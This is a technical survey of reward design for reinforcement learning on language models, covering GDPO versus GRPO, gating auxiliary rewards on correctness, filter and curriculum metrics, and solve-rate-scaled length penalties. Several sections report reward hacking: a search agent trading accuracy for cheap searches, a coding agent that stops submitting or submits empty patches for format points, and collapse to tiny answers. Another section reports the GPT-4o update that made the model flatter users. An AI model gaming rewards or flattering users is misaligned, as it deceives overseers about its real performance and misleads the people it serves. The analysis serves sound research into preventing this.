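With two terms, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. The third term made GDPO's programs crash less often, but they also passed fewer tests, and GDPO's lead on that measure nearly disappeared. With three terms, GDPO still had lower rates of errors and overlong answers than GRPO.

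### Later tests disagree

Several teams have since tried GDPO on other tasks. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026) found it about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average in visual question answering. Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (*BalCapRL*, 2026) got better image captions with GDPO than with GRPO.

Three other papers, each promoting its own replacement for GDPO, report less favourable results for it. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests GDPO on maths with a length limit and on tool use. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also combines maths with a length reward. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tool calling with two or three rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent.

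| Study | Task and model | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | maths, 4B | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| same | maths, 8B | 33.3 | 46.3 | 14.7 |
| same | tool use, 3B | 36.1 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| same | tool use, 7B | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | maths, 7B | 47.8 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| *GD²PO* | two rewards, 1.5B | – | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| same | two rewards, 3B | – | 61.2 | 61.6 |
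| same | two rewards, 8B | – | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| same | three rewards, 1.5B | – | 47.8 | 55.3 |
| same | three rewards, 3B | – | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| same | three rewards, 8B | – | 56.9 | 60.7 |

On tool use, GDPO mostly matches or somewhat outperforms GRPO. On maths, its results range from a nine-point lead over GRPO to a collapse.

In the collapsed runs, 98% and 100% of the answers met the length limit while accuracy fell to about half its starting value, the failure GDPO was supposed to prevent. The batch step may be the cause, but the evidence is mixed. Separate normalisation without it reached 38.8% and 45.4% on the same maths tests. On tool use, however, the version without the batch step failed, leaving the 7B model at 44.3%, below its untrained score. The original GDPO experiments also failed occasionally without the batch step, and *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules, found it important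 for stable training. These runs may simply be fragile, since GDPO's results rose and fell without a clear pattern when Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9.

DVAO, the paper's own method, did best among the ways of combining the two rewards, with 42.2% and 47.5% on maths. It weights each term by its spread within the group, which undoes the separate division by that spread. The result is GRPO's summed reward minus its mean, divided by a somewhat larger number than GRPO uses. When every answer in a group is wrong, the designer's weight cancels again. Separate normalisation can't be essential if a method this close to plain GRPO did best.

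### A rare miss can cost more than a wrong answer

Wang, Chen and colleagues identify a weakness in the method itself, which is that a term keeps its influence even when almost every attempt already earns it. Suppose that seven of eight answers are within the length limit and four of the eight are correct, including the one over the limit. With equal weights, the advantages before GDPO's batch step are as follows.

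| Answer | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| correct and short (three answers) | +1.29 | +1.38 |
| correct but too long (one) | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| wrong but short (four) | −0.77 | −0.62 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer like a wrong one. GDPO pushes it down more than twice as hard as a wrong one, because missing the limit is rare in this group. The same normalisation also gives extra credit to a rare success. The extra penalty matters most on hard problems, where the correct answers are often the long ones. Chance makes the problem worse, since when almost every attempt earns a term, the one that misses it may just have been unlucky. For ordinary GRPO, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in an update rises as the variance of the reward falls.

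In the experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues, GDPO cut the average answer from 2,212 tokens to 487, but accuracy fell by five points. Their alternative lowers a term's weight as its average reward nears the maximum. It averaged 856 tokens and reached 49.9% accuracy, slightly above the untrained model.

The strict version of *GD²PO* instead discards every attempt whose advantages have opposite signs, because they cancel when added. In the example, it would drop the long correct answer and the short wrong ones, and learn only from the three short correct answers. It doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the correctness advantages are then all zero. The filter treats zero as neutral, so correctly formatted wrong answers pass through with their full advantage. With two rewards, this version was 1.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than the better of GRPO and GDPO, but repeated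 runs of the same method varied by about that much or more. In a later run in *GPDPO* (2026), this version's correctness reward finished at 1.40, slightly below GRPO's 1.42.

### Five terms at once

Each term's share shrinks as more terms are added. After the batch step, correctness has a weight of about 0.71 if it is one of two unrelated terms with equal weights, and about 0.45 if it is one of five.

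Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried separate normalisation on a search agent with five reward terms: answer quality, grounding in sources, cost, redundant searches and a penalty on actions. (Verma's method and NVIDIA's are different, though both are abbreviated GDPO.) None of the four versions tested did better than a single summed reward in which bonuses depended on correctness. One of the four had learned nothing by about step 250, which Verma attributes to dilution of the answer-quality signal.

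Verma's main explanation is that the terms are correlated, so their separate advantages contradict one another. That fits only some of the terms. Good searching improves both the answer and its grounding, so those two advantages should reinforce each other, but it also costs more, so the cost term's advantage opposes them. The book's other explanation is that the dependence on correctness had already solved the problem that separate normalisation addresses, which agrees with NVIDIA's length experiments. Verma calls the outcome a clean negative, but that is too strong because one version crashed, another ran out of memory at about step 213, and no value was recorded for the best result of a third.

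### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Adding a reward can also weaken the others in a widely used product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting the flattery.

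OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reports neither the weights nor a test of the new reward alone. It doesn't explain how it combines its rewards either, so the arithmetic of GRPO and GDPO may not apply. But in any normalised sum, a new term shrinks the share of the old ones even if their weights stay the same.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined update were mostly good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI judges models in its user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well in them.

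## A search agent with five rewards, and gating on correctness

A designer can count the auxiliary terms only when the answer is right, instead of normalising the terms differently. Verma adopted this rule, called a *gate*, after a reward with five terms made a search agent worse at answering questions. Later tests by other teams mostly favour gating, but a gate doesn't help on tasks the model never solves, and it relies heavily on the program that checks the answers.

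### Five terms, added together

The agent is a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded it only when its answer exactly matched the reference. Accuracy rose, then levelled off around step 2,000, below the accuracy of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent.

Next, Verma replaced exact matching with F1, which here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris, France" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. This partial credit made rewards differ more often within a group, and training improved somewhat. But the model still often answered from memory, which works only for facts it has already learned, when it should have searched.

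Verma therefore added four terms for how the agent works.

| Term | Effect on the reward | What the program measures | Behaviour it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer overlap | adds F1, from 0 to 1 | words shared with the reference answer | wrong answers |
| grounding | adds | whether the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages | answering from memory |
| cost | subtracts | number of searches and turns | needless searching |
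| redundancy | subtracts | similarity between queries | repeated searches |
| action validity | subtracts | malformed tool calls | broken syntax |

The reward was a weighted sum,

$$R = F_1 + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M,$$

where $G$ is grounding, $C$ cost, $D$ redundancy and $M$ malformed calls. Only the first term depends on whether the answer is right.

Suppose an agent is asked where the director of *Titanic* was born, and a grounded answer adds 0.3 to the reward while each search subtracts 0.05. If the agent searches once, finds an article about the film and copies "United States" from it, the answer is wrong, since James Cameron was born in Canada, but the agent still earns 0.25. If it searches three times and gives the same wrong answer, it earns 0.15. A correct answer would earn far more than either, but if every attempt in the group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the one that searched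 least.

### The score rises and the answers get worse

At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000, its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Its grounding score was about 88%.

Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot, but the accompanying table shows only about one query per question at step 1,000. The table's figure is more consistent with the reward, because two of the penalties discourage further searches. It would also help explain the loss of accuracy, since many test questions need a second search that builds on the first. In an earlier run, allowing the agent four turns raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 percentage points.

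Training collapsed at step 1,302, as responses grew until they reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit itself is unlikely to have been the cause. The sum of five reward terms may have been, but other parts of the training could also have made the responses grow.

### Correctness alone also failed

Removing the four auxiliary terms didn't solve the problem. In a later run rewarded only for F1, the agent made many redundant searches without answering better, and its outputs lost their variety. Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

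The model searched needlessly because, with no cost term, an extra search that did nothing for the answer didn't lower the reward. Verma suggests that the F1 run collapsed because it had no other reward terms to guide the model when the signal from F1 faded. This is plausible, since rollouts with equal F1 scores can still differ in grounding or cost. But the exact-match run had no auxiliary terms either, and by step 2,000 it had only levelled off. So a reward for correctness alone doesn't always lead to collapse, and something else about the F1 run may have contributed.

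### Paying for behaviour only when the answer is right

Verma's repair keeps all five terms but multiplies the last four by a gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The gate, $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$, is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. In the *Titanic* example, both wrong answers now get a reward of 0 if they share no words with the reference, so a group of such answers no longer trains the agent to search less. If one attempt in the group succeeds, all the wrong ones get the same negative advantage, no matter how tidy their searches were.

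As F1 goes from 0 to 1, $\sigma(F_1)$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the gate is close to a constant multiple of F1. Multiplying the auxiliary terms by F1 itself would probably work about as well.

A gate also limits how much accuracy the model can trade for good behaviour. Take a simpler reward, with 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of up to $\beta$. When every answer can earn the bonus, the loss of accuracy can be as large as $\beta$, which on hard tasks may be all of the model's successes. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, a policy with accuracy $p$ has an average reward between $p$ and $(1+\beta)p$. To beat a policy with accuracy $p_A$, another policy therefore needs an accuracy of more than

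$$\frac{p_A}{1+\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the model can lose at most a sixth of its successes. If it solves 5% of its tasks, its accuracy can fall no lower than about 4.2%.

A gate also corrects the earlier ranking, which placed the tidy policy above the more accurate one. If only correct answers can earn the format bonus of 0.2, the tidy policy scores 0.36 and the more accurate one about 0.42, assuming the more accurate policy formats right and wrong answers equally often. As before, these limits hold only if training raises the average reward.

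If penalties apply only when the answer is correct, nothing discourages an agent from making twenty identical searches on a question it can't answer. *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains a search agent that needs to try many different queries, avoids this by gating only its bonus for search effort. It multiplies that bonus by a graded score for the answer, but applies its penalties for malformed and repetitive output whether or not the answer is right.

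### Hard, threshold and smooth gates

Gates differ in how they treat partly correct answers. A *hard gate* opens only for a correct answer. A *threshold gate* opens fully once the score passes a set value. A *smooth gate*, such as Verma's, opens further as the score rises. The table shows how far each gate would open for four answers when the reference answer is "Paris".

| Answer | F1 | Hard gate (exact match) | Threshold gate (F1 of at least 0.5) | Smooth gate |
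|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris or Lyon | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Paris, France | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The hard gate rejects the correct answer "Paris, France", and the threshold gate gives full credit to "Paris or Lyon", which names two cities instead of choosing one. The smooth gate gives partial credit to both answers, so its error is smaller in each case.

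Verma prefers a smooth gate for a different reason, arguing that a hard gate's jump from 0 to 1 makes the reward non-differentiable and the updates unstable. But policy gradients don't require a differentiable reward, because they differentiate the log-probability of an output and use the reward only as a number. Models also learn from exact-match checks, which aren't differentiable either. Even with a hard gate, the average reward changes smoothly during training because the output probabilities do.

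A smooth gate gives graded credit. Two half-right answers can earn different rewards if one has better support in the retrieved passages, so the model can learn about grounding before it gets many answers fully right. If the checker returns only right or wrong, a smooth gate takes just two values and works the same way as a hard one.

Designs also differ in how they reward a correct answer reached by a poor process. *HaPRL* (2026), on an agent that searches for information about images, multiplies correctness by a process score for the quality of the search. A correct answer with a process score of zero earns no more than a wrong one. With this design, the model can still learn from a group of correct answers which searches were better. It also saves computing, because the process judge has to evaluate only the correct attempts.

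*StructReward* (2026) gives 0.25 for a correct final answer. If the answer is correct, it adds up to about 0.86 for steps that match a reference solution, so a model that reaches the right answer by an unexpected route loses most of the reward. A format term worth 0.10 is not gated on correctness, so under ordinary GRPO it can still dominate in a group where every answer is wrong, whatever its weight.

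### How strong the evidence from this agent is

Verma ran several versions of the training to find out which parts of the reward mattered, but didn't finish all of them.

| Version | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | stopped at about step 600 | needless searches, then collapse |
| five terms without a gate | finished | survived, but performed worse and declined |
| gate fixed at a constant value | finished | described as the worst of the changes to the reward's structure |
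| gated, without Clip-Cov | finished | survived, but accuracy swung up and down |
| gated, without grounding | ran out of memory at about step 618 | grounding seems to matter |
| gated, without cost | paused at about step 250 | none yet |
| gated, without redundancy | not started | none yet |

The second row weakens the claim that adding the terms together caused the earlier collapse, because training didn't collapse here, although the ungated reward did worse. One likely reason is Clip-Cov, which Verma had added by the time of the final agent. It keeps the model's outputs varied by limiting updates to tokens that are already likely and strongly rewarded. The ablations therefore support Verma's narrower conclusion that the gate improves what the agent learns but isn't what prevents collapse.

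The third row is puzzling. If a gate has the same value for every answer, the reward is the ungated sum with different weights, and any difference between the second and third rows must come from those weights, other settings or chance.

The measurements are also uncertain. In two tests with 500 questions from each dataset, the final agent averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't found out why. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall that is the main evidence of reward hacking. The fall could still be real, because a difference between two test set-ups needn't affect a comparison made within one of them. But the result comes from a single run with one model, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

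The gated agent wasn't especially strong either. In Verma's comparison with published results, it beat the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 on two of six datasets but averaged 28.2% to Search-R1's 33.9%.

### Tests by other teams

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on an agent in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a model to fix bugs in software projects over many turns. The outcome reward was −2 if the agent never submitted its work, −1 if it submitted without changing anything, 0 for a change that failed the tests and 10 for one that passed. The agent could also earn small rewards on each turn, such as 0.1 for correct format. One version added all the rewards together, while the other counted the small rewards only if the outcome reward was high enough.

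| SWE-bench Verified | Before this training | Direct sum, step 100 | Gated, step 75 | Gated, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent submits its work | 47.6% | 1.4% | 93.8% | 80.6% |
| agent changes the code | 19.6% | 0.2% | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| bug fixed | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With the direct sum, the agent almost stopped submitting, possibly because of the relative sizes of the rewards. Submitting ends the episode, and an empty submission scores only 1 point more than no submission. Ten more turns in the correct format also earn 1 point, so an agent that rarely fixes a bug can score higher by continuing until it runs out of turns.

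The gate removed this incentive, and submissions became much more common. But at step 75 the agent submitted 93.8% of the time and changed the code only 22.4% of the time, so most of its submissions were empty. It had learned to get −1 instead of −2, which is the easiest improvement in the outcome reward itself. It fixed about one bug in 500, the same as before training. The gate prevented a collapse but did not improve the target skill, and the task was probably too hard for the experiment to show an improvement.

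Sun and colleagues describe a gate that closes when the agent submits nothing or makes no change. Such a gate checks only whether the agent attempted the task, not whether it succeeded, so an agent could open it with a useless edit.

A second agent had the same problem with a simpler reward. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer hard medical questions through long searches. When the reward included a separate format score, the model learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before its context ran out, because a complete response earned format points. The final reward removed this incentive by giving 0 for any wrong answer, 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format, and 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format.

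Two studies outside agent training compare gated and ungated rewards more closely. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained models to reason over long documents, with a process reward for mentioning the facts that the answer depends on. The average score was 59.0 when only correct answers could receive this reward and 57.1 when all answers could. The gap was about 5 points on two of the benchmarks that require the most reasoning.

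The total reward was higher without the gate, even though the outcome and process rewards were both lower, because the ungated total includes process points for wrong answers, which the gated total leaves out.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained a model on multi-part maths problems, with a language model judging both whether the final proof was correct and how good the reasoning was. Accuracy was 45.7% with a hard gate, 41.3% with a softer gate that allowed some reward for wrong answers, and 39.1% with a plain weighted sum. This is the order we would expect if gating helps, but the test had only 46 problems, so the difference is between 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. Without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers received a high score for their reasoning, which is more informative than the differences in accuracy.

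NVIDIA's experiments with a length reward, described above, also favoured paying it only for correct answers.

Some summed rewards work well without a gate. The search agent in *CAS* trained successfully even though Zhu and colleagues rewarded correct format on wrong answers. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, and added two process terms to the correctness reward without a gate. One measured how much of the evidence the explanation covered, and the other measured whether the explanation accounted for the evidence rather than the reverse. Each term improved average accuracy over correctness alone. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% with both terms, compared with 50.3% and 50.2% when only one was used.

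Terms like these may be safer because a model can't easily earn them without getting closer to the right answer, whereas it can earn format points without making any progress on the problem. A gate is therefore most useful for terms that a model can easily earn with a wrong answer.

### When almost nothing is correct

When every answer is wrong, a gate that gives no reward for wrong answers leaves the model with no reward to learn from, the same cold start as with an outcome reward alone. Verma's gate worked partly because F1 gave credit for partly right answers, so the model still received some reward on many questions. For harder tasks, Verma recommends first training on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

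Verma also suggests dividing the auxiliary terms into three classes:

- Checks for valid syntax, safety and repeated actions apply to every attempt.
- Rewards for progress require a program to verify that something has changed, for example that a web form now contains the correct values. A click on the form is not enough.
- Rewards for efficiency and style depend on success or verified progress.

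Leaving some terms outside the gate preserves some training signal when every attempt fails, but it brings back part of the original problem, because only those terms then differ between attempts.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the usual gate. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the method uses only the outcome reward. When every answer is wrong, the outcome reward cannot distinguish between them, so the method switches to the step scores of a process reward model (PRM). An ordinary gate would block the process reward in this case.

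Such groups are common. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. An ordinary correctness gate would block every process point on those problems.

Agrawal and colleagues trained on school and competition maths and tested on six benchmarks. The table gives the plain average for the smaller model.

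| Training, 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation | 26.6% |
| PRM scores on every problem, no outcome reward | 21.7% |
| PRM scores only in all-wrong groups | 27.8% |

The method beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points, but two thirds of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. It beat Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores, by only 1.2 points. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points. (Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%. Those are averages of relative gains, so a rise from two to three solved problems on a small test counts as 50%.)

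The version in the third row of the table dropped the outcome reward altogether, so it shows that the PRM alone was a poor training signal, but doesn't test an ungated sum. Cheng and colleagues also saw collapses when they relied on a PRM.

It is unclear whether a PRM is reliable where this method needs it. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. On a selected set of hard problems, the outcome reward stayed close to zero with both their method and ordinary GRPO. However, a second PRM, not used in training, scored their model's reasoning higher than that of a model trained on PRM scores alone. The fallback may therefore improve the steps before it produces any correct answers, but the evidence that it eventually produces them is modest. The experiments cover only maths, so the approach remains untested on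 agents.

### When the checker is wrong

A gate increases what the model gains by passing the answer check. Suppose a rollout's auxiliary terms add up to 0.5. In a plain sum, it gets 1.5 if the checker accepts the answer and 0.5 if not, a difference of 1. With Verma's gate, it gets about 1.37 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. So the model gains over a third more by getting a wrong answer past the checker, and loses over a third more when the checker rejects a correct one.

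Both errors occur with F1. "Paris or Lyon" opens the smooth gate by 0.31, and with longer reference answers a model can increase its overlap by including many likely words. Conversely, in one of Verma's sample log entries, an agent asked for the capital of Burkina Faso correctly named Ouagadougou, but in a full sentence, so its exact-match score was 0 and its F1 was 0.31. The gate would open by only about 0.18, and the agent would lose most of the credit for good searching.

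A language model can recognise such answers as correct, but it makes other mistakes. Tu and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen verdicts by hand and agreed with 19. That is reassuring for a test set, but a judge's mistakes matter more in training, which reinforces whatever kinds of wrong answers the judge accepts.

Even a perfect checker can't distinguish an answer the model found from one it guessed. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) therefore adds a gate in the opposite direction. Its agent must record the facts it finds, and if it answers before recording any, it gets no outcome reward even for a correct answer. This prevents the model from earning that reward with a lucky guess, but also forces it to search for facts it already knows.

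## Letting only the target metric steer training

A gate determines the reward for a single rollout. Training systems also measure progress over many rollouts and use the results to choose tasks, discard groups of rollouts, adjust reward weights and penalties, or pick which saved copy of the model to keep. A measurement used this way is called an *adaptive signal*. If the signal is the total reward, it rises even when the model has only learned the format, and the system then adapts as if the model had improved at the task.

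Suppose a correct answer earns 0.8 and correct formatting earns 0.2. A *curriculum*, a rule that chooses tasks by difficulty, moves to harder problems when the average reward passes 0.5. At first, the model solves 40% of its problems and formats 20% of its answers correctly, for an average of 0.36. Once it formats 95% correctly, the average is 0.51 and the curriculum switches to harder problems, although the model still solves 40%. The harder problems then produce more groups in which every answer is wrong, where formatting has the most influence.

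To avoid this, designers can keep the auxiliary terms in the reward but base every adaptive choice on the target metric alone. During training, they usually use the share of correct answers on the training tasks in place of the held-out score, because the system already has it.

### Discarding groups by accuracy or by total reward

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a filter called dynamic sampling. The system generates a group of answers to each problem, drops the problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps generating until the batch is full. The paper added its techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

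DAPO's reward also includes an auxiliary length penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480, so two wrong answers can earn different total rewards if one runs long. The filter still drops their group if no answer in it is correct, because it is based on the number of correct answers rather than total reward.

The open-source training software verl lets users choose which metric the filter uses. The official DAPO recipes use accuracy, but users can instead choose a score that may include every reward term, depending on the reward code. If it does, a group of all-wrong answers stays in the batch whenever their total rewards differ.

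Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, measured what this setting does. The reward was

$$R = O - \lambda \min(\ell/512,\ 1),$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $\lambda$ was 0.3 in the main test. Five wrong answers of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 characters would get advantages of about 1.1, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and −1.7, so GRPO would teach the model to fail briefly. Yu took the idea from a real search agent whose answers had shrunk from about 24 characters to 7 under a hand-tuned reward.

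Yu trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, for 40 steps each, with 32 problems per step and a group of five attempts at each problem. The first version used every group, the second ignored groups whose total rewards were all the same, and the third ignored groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. Ignoring a group meant setting its advantages to zero, so all three versions trained on batches of the same size.

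The model started at an exact-match accuracy of about 0.715. Across four runs per setup, it ended at 0.080 with no filter, 0.040 with the filter on total reward and 0.754 with the filter on correctness. In the two failed setups, the final answers were only about 3 to 18 tokens long. While training was healthy, the correctness filter removed 16 to 24 of the 32 groups per step, but the total-reward filter removed only about 2, so using it was almost the same as not filtering. In one run at each model size, Yu saw the total-reward filter remove all 32 groups, but only after collapse had made the model's answers identical.

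#### The same test with real deletion

In a second test, Yu used verl's own DAPO trainer, which deletes groups and generates replacements, and changed only the filter setting. When the trainer filtered by total reward, accuracy fell from 0.716 to 0.160 and answers shrank from 266 tokens to 14. Filtering by accuracy instead raised accuracy from 0.714 to 0.763, and answers grew slightly longer.

When the trainer filtered by total reward, enough groups passed in each of the 40 steps that it never had to generate a second batch. Filtering by accuracy required a second batch in 29 of the 40 steps and about 1.7 times as many batches overall. Filtering by total reward was the broken setting, but it produced no error or warning, and a team watching only its computing bill might prefer it.

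Reusing DAPO's filter with a composite score can cause this problem. Yu stresses that DAPO itself is not at fault, because its published recipe filters by accuracy.

#### When the wrong filter did no harm

Yu varied the reward, the task and the training method. Every figure in the table comes from a single run, except those in the first row.

| Final accuracy | No filter | Filter on total reward | Filter on correctness |
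|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B, $\lambda$ = 0.3 (mean of four runs) | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.754 |
| same, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.764 |
| same, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.736 |
| MATH, 7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| GSM8K, longest wrong answer scores best | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.754 |
| GSM8K, format term instead of length | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.769 |
| GSM8K, no division by the standard deviation | 0.718 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
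| MATH, 7B, no division | 0.675 | 0.639 | 0.665 |

The format term penalized wrong answers that lacked the expected answer marker, and no version collapsed. Yu suggests that a shortcut is most dangerous when it ruins the answer. A model can add a marker and still solve the problem, but it can't solve much in one or two tokens. The study therefore provides strong evidence about short-answer penalties but little evidence against format rewards. However, 40 steps may be too few for slower damage to appear.

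Without the division, the filter made little difference, which agrees with Wang's experiments in ALFWorld. The wrong filter also does damage only when some groups contain only wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of GSM8K produced at most one such group in 32.

Yu also reports that setting the advantages of an all-wrong group to zero has no effect when the reward is only right or wrong, because they are already zero. The choice of filter metric therefore matters only when the reward includes something besides the outcome. A first run on simulated airline customer service had suggested that zeroing the advantages lowered the score by 0.15, but the difference disappeared with a second random seed. Deleting all-wrong groups and generating replacements can still help, because the model then trains on different problems.

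### Choosing tasks by solve rate

A filter like DAPO's uses compute to generate answers that it then discards, whereas a curriculum selects problems predicted to be useful. Before training, Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had the model attempt each of 37,970 maths problems eight times, and sorted the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. During training, the method estimates the standard deviation of rewards within a group for each bin. It usually picks problems from the bins with the largest estimates, but occasionally returns to neglected bins in case the model has improved on them.

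Training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's held-out accuracy from 37.5% to a best of 42.9% with this curriculum and 41.6% with randomly chosen problems. In one setting Koyluoglu tested, the curriculum and DAPO's filter reached similar accuracy, but the filter needed 2.1 times as many rollouts.

These maths rewards scored answers only as right or wrong, so the standard deviation for a problem with solve rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which depends only on $p$. With a composite reward, it also depends on the other terms. Suppose correct formatting earns as much as a correct answer, and the model formats half of its answers correctly on every problem, whether or not the answers are right. A problem it never solves then has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one it solves 10% of the time has 0.58, compared with 0 and 0.30 for correctness alone. A curriculum based on the total reward would therefore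 barely distinguish the two problems.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026), a paper on matching problems to a model's ability, partly defends composite rewards by proving that saturated terms drop out of GRPO's advantages. A saturated term also doesn't affect a curriculum based on the spread of rewards, but it does distort one based on the average reward. In the opening example, perfect formatting would permanently add 0.2 to the average.

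Moving to harder problems too early can harm the model. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), moving from medium problems to moderately harder ones improved the final model, but moving to still harder ones consistently made it worse across three random seeds.

The share of uninformative groups can also mislead designers. Koyluoglu's curriculum removed between 55% and 96% of these groups, depending on how many problems and attempts each step used, but the share removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The largest gain, 2.1 points, came when the curriculum removed only 57%. The variety of difficulty within a step predicted the gain much better, but when Koyluoglu increased that variety, accuracy rose much less than the correlation implied. Variety would therefore also be a poor thing to optimise in place of accuracy.

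### Scaling a length penalty by the solve rate

Length penalties do most damage on hard problems, so several designs weaken the penalty when the model rarely succeeds. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use the reward

$$R = O - \beta\,\ell\,\max(p,\ 1/K),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens and $p$ is the share of the $K$ attempts at this problem that are correct. With eight attempts, each token costs $\beta$ if all are right and $\beta/8$ if only one is.

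If all eight answers are wrong, the penalty is still $\beta/8$ per token, because the formula sets a minimum weight of $1/K$. In such a group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the shortest wrong answer still gets a full-size advantage. The solve rate then has no effect in the groups the design is supposed to protect.

The scaling does work in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The standard deviation is nearly the same when one of eight answers is correct as when seven are, so dividing by it preserves the sevenfold difference in the penalty. The division cancels an adjustment for difficulty in the reward only when the answers are all right or all wrong, although *ExpThink* (2026) argues that it cancels any such adjustment. *ExpThink* instead divides by the number of correct answers. Under its formula, the gap between a short and a long correct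 answer shrinks as more answers are correct, which seems to work against its aim of demanding brevity only where the model is reliable.

After 100 training steps, Xiang and colleagues had cut the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers by about half without a significant loss of accuracy. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.41 times before training. The minimum length penalty did no visible damage, perhaps because the run was short and the starting model was good at maths.

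The evidence for the solve-rate scaling itself is weaker. Another team's model, trained with a fixed penalty on correct answers only, reached a ratio of 4.57. Xiang and colleagues compared published models with different training histories, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the scaling added.

In *Ada-RS*, Ge, Li and colleagues at PayPal (2026) adapted the idea to a shopping assistant that calls tools. They multiply the penalty by the plain solve rate, with no minimum, so the penalty is zero when every attempt fails. All the rewards in the group are then zero, and GRPO has no differences to amplify.

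Their method also uses the composite reward to filter individual answers, keeping those with above-average rewards and dropping most of the others. That is fairly safe here. In an all-wrong group, every answer has the same reward, so the filter can't favour short ones. With the 0.01 penalty per sentence they used in one experiment, a correct answer in a mixed group outranks a wrong one unless its number of sentences times the solve rate exceeds 100.

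The best-documented version chose the right tool call 89.2% of the time, using 88 tokens on average and writing out its reasoning in 6% of cases. It also needed an extra loss term to keep training stable, without which accuracy was 63.8% and the model always reasoned at length. The main comparisons don't include a fixed penalty, so they don't isolate the effect of the solve rate either.

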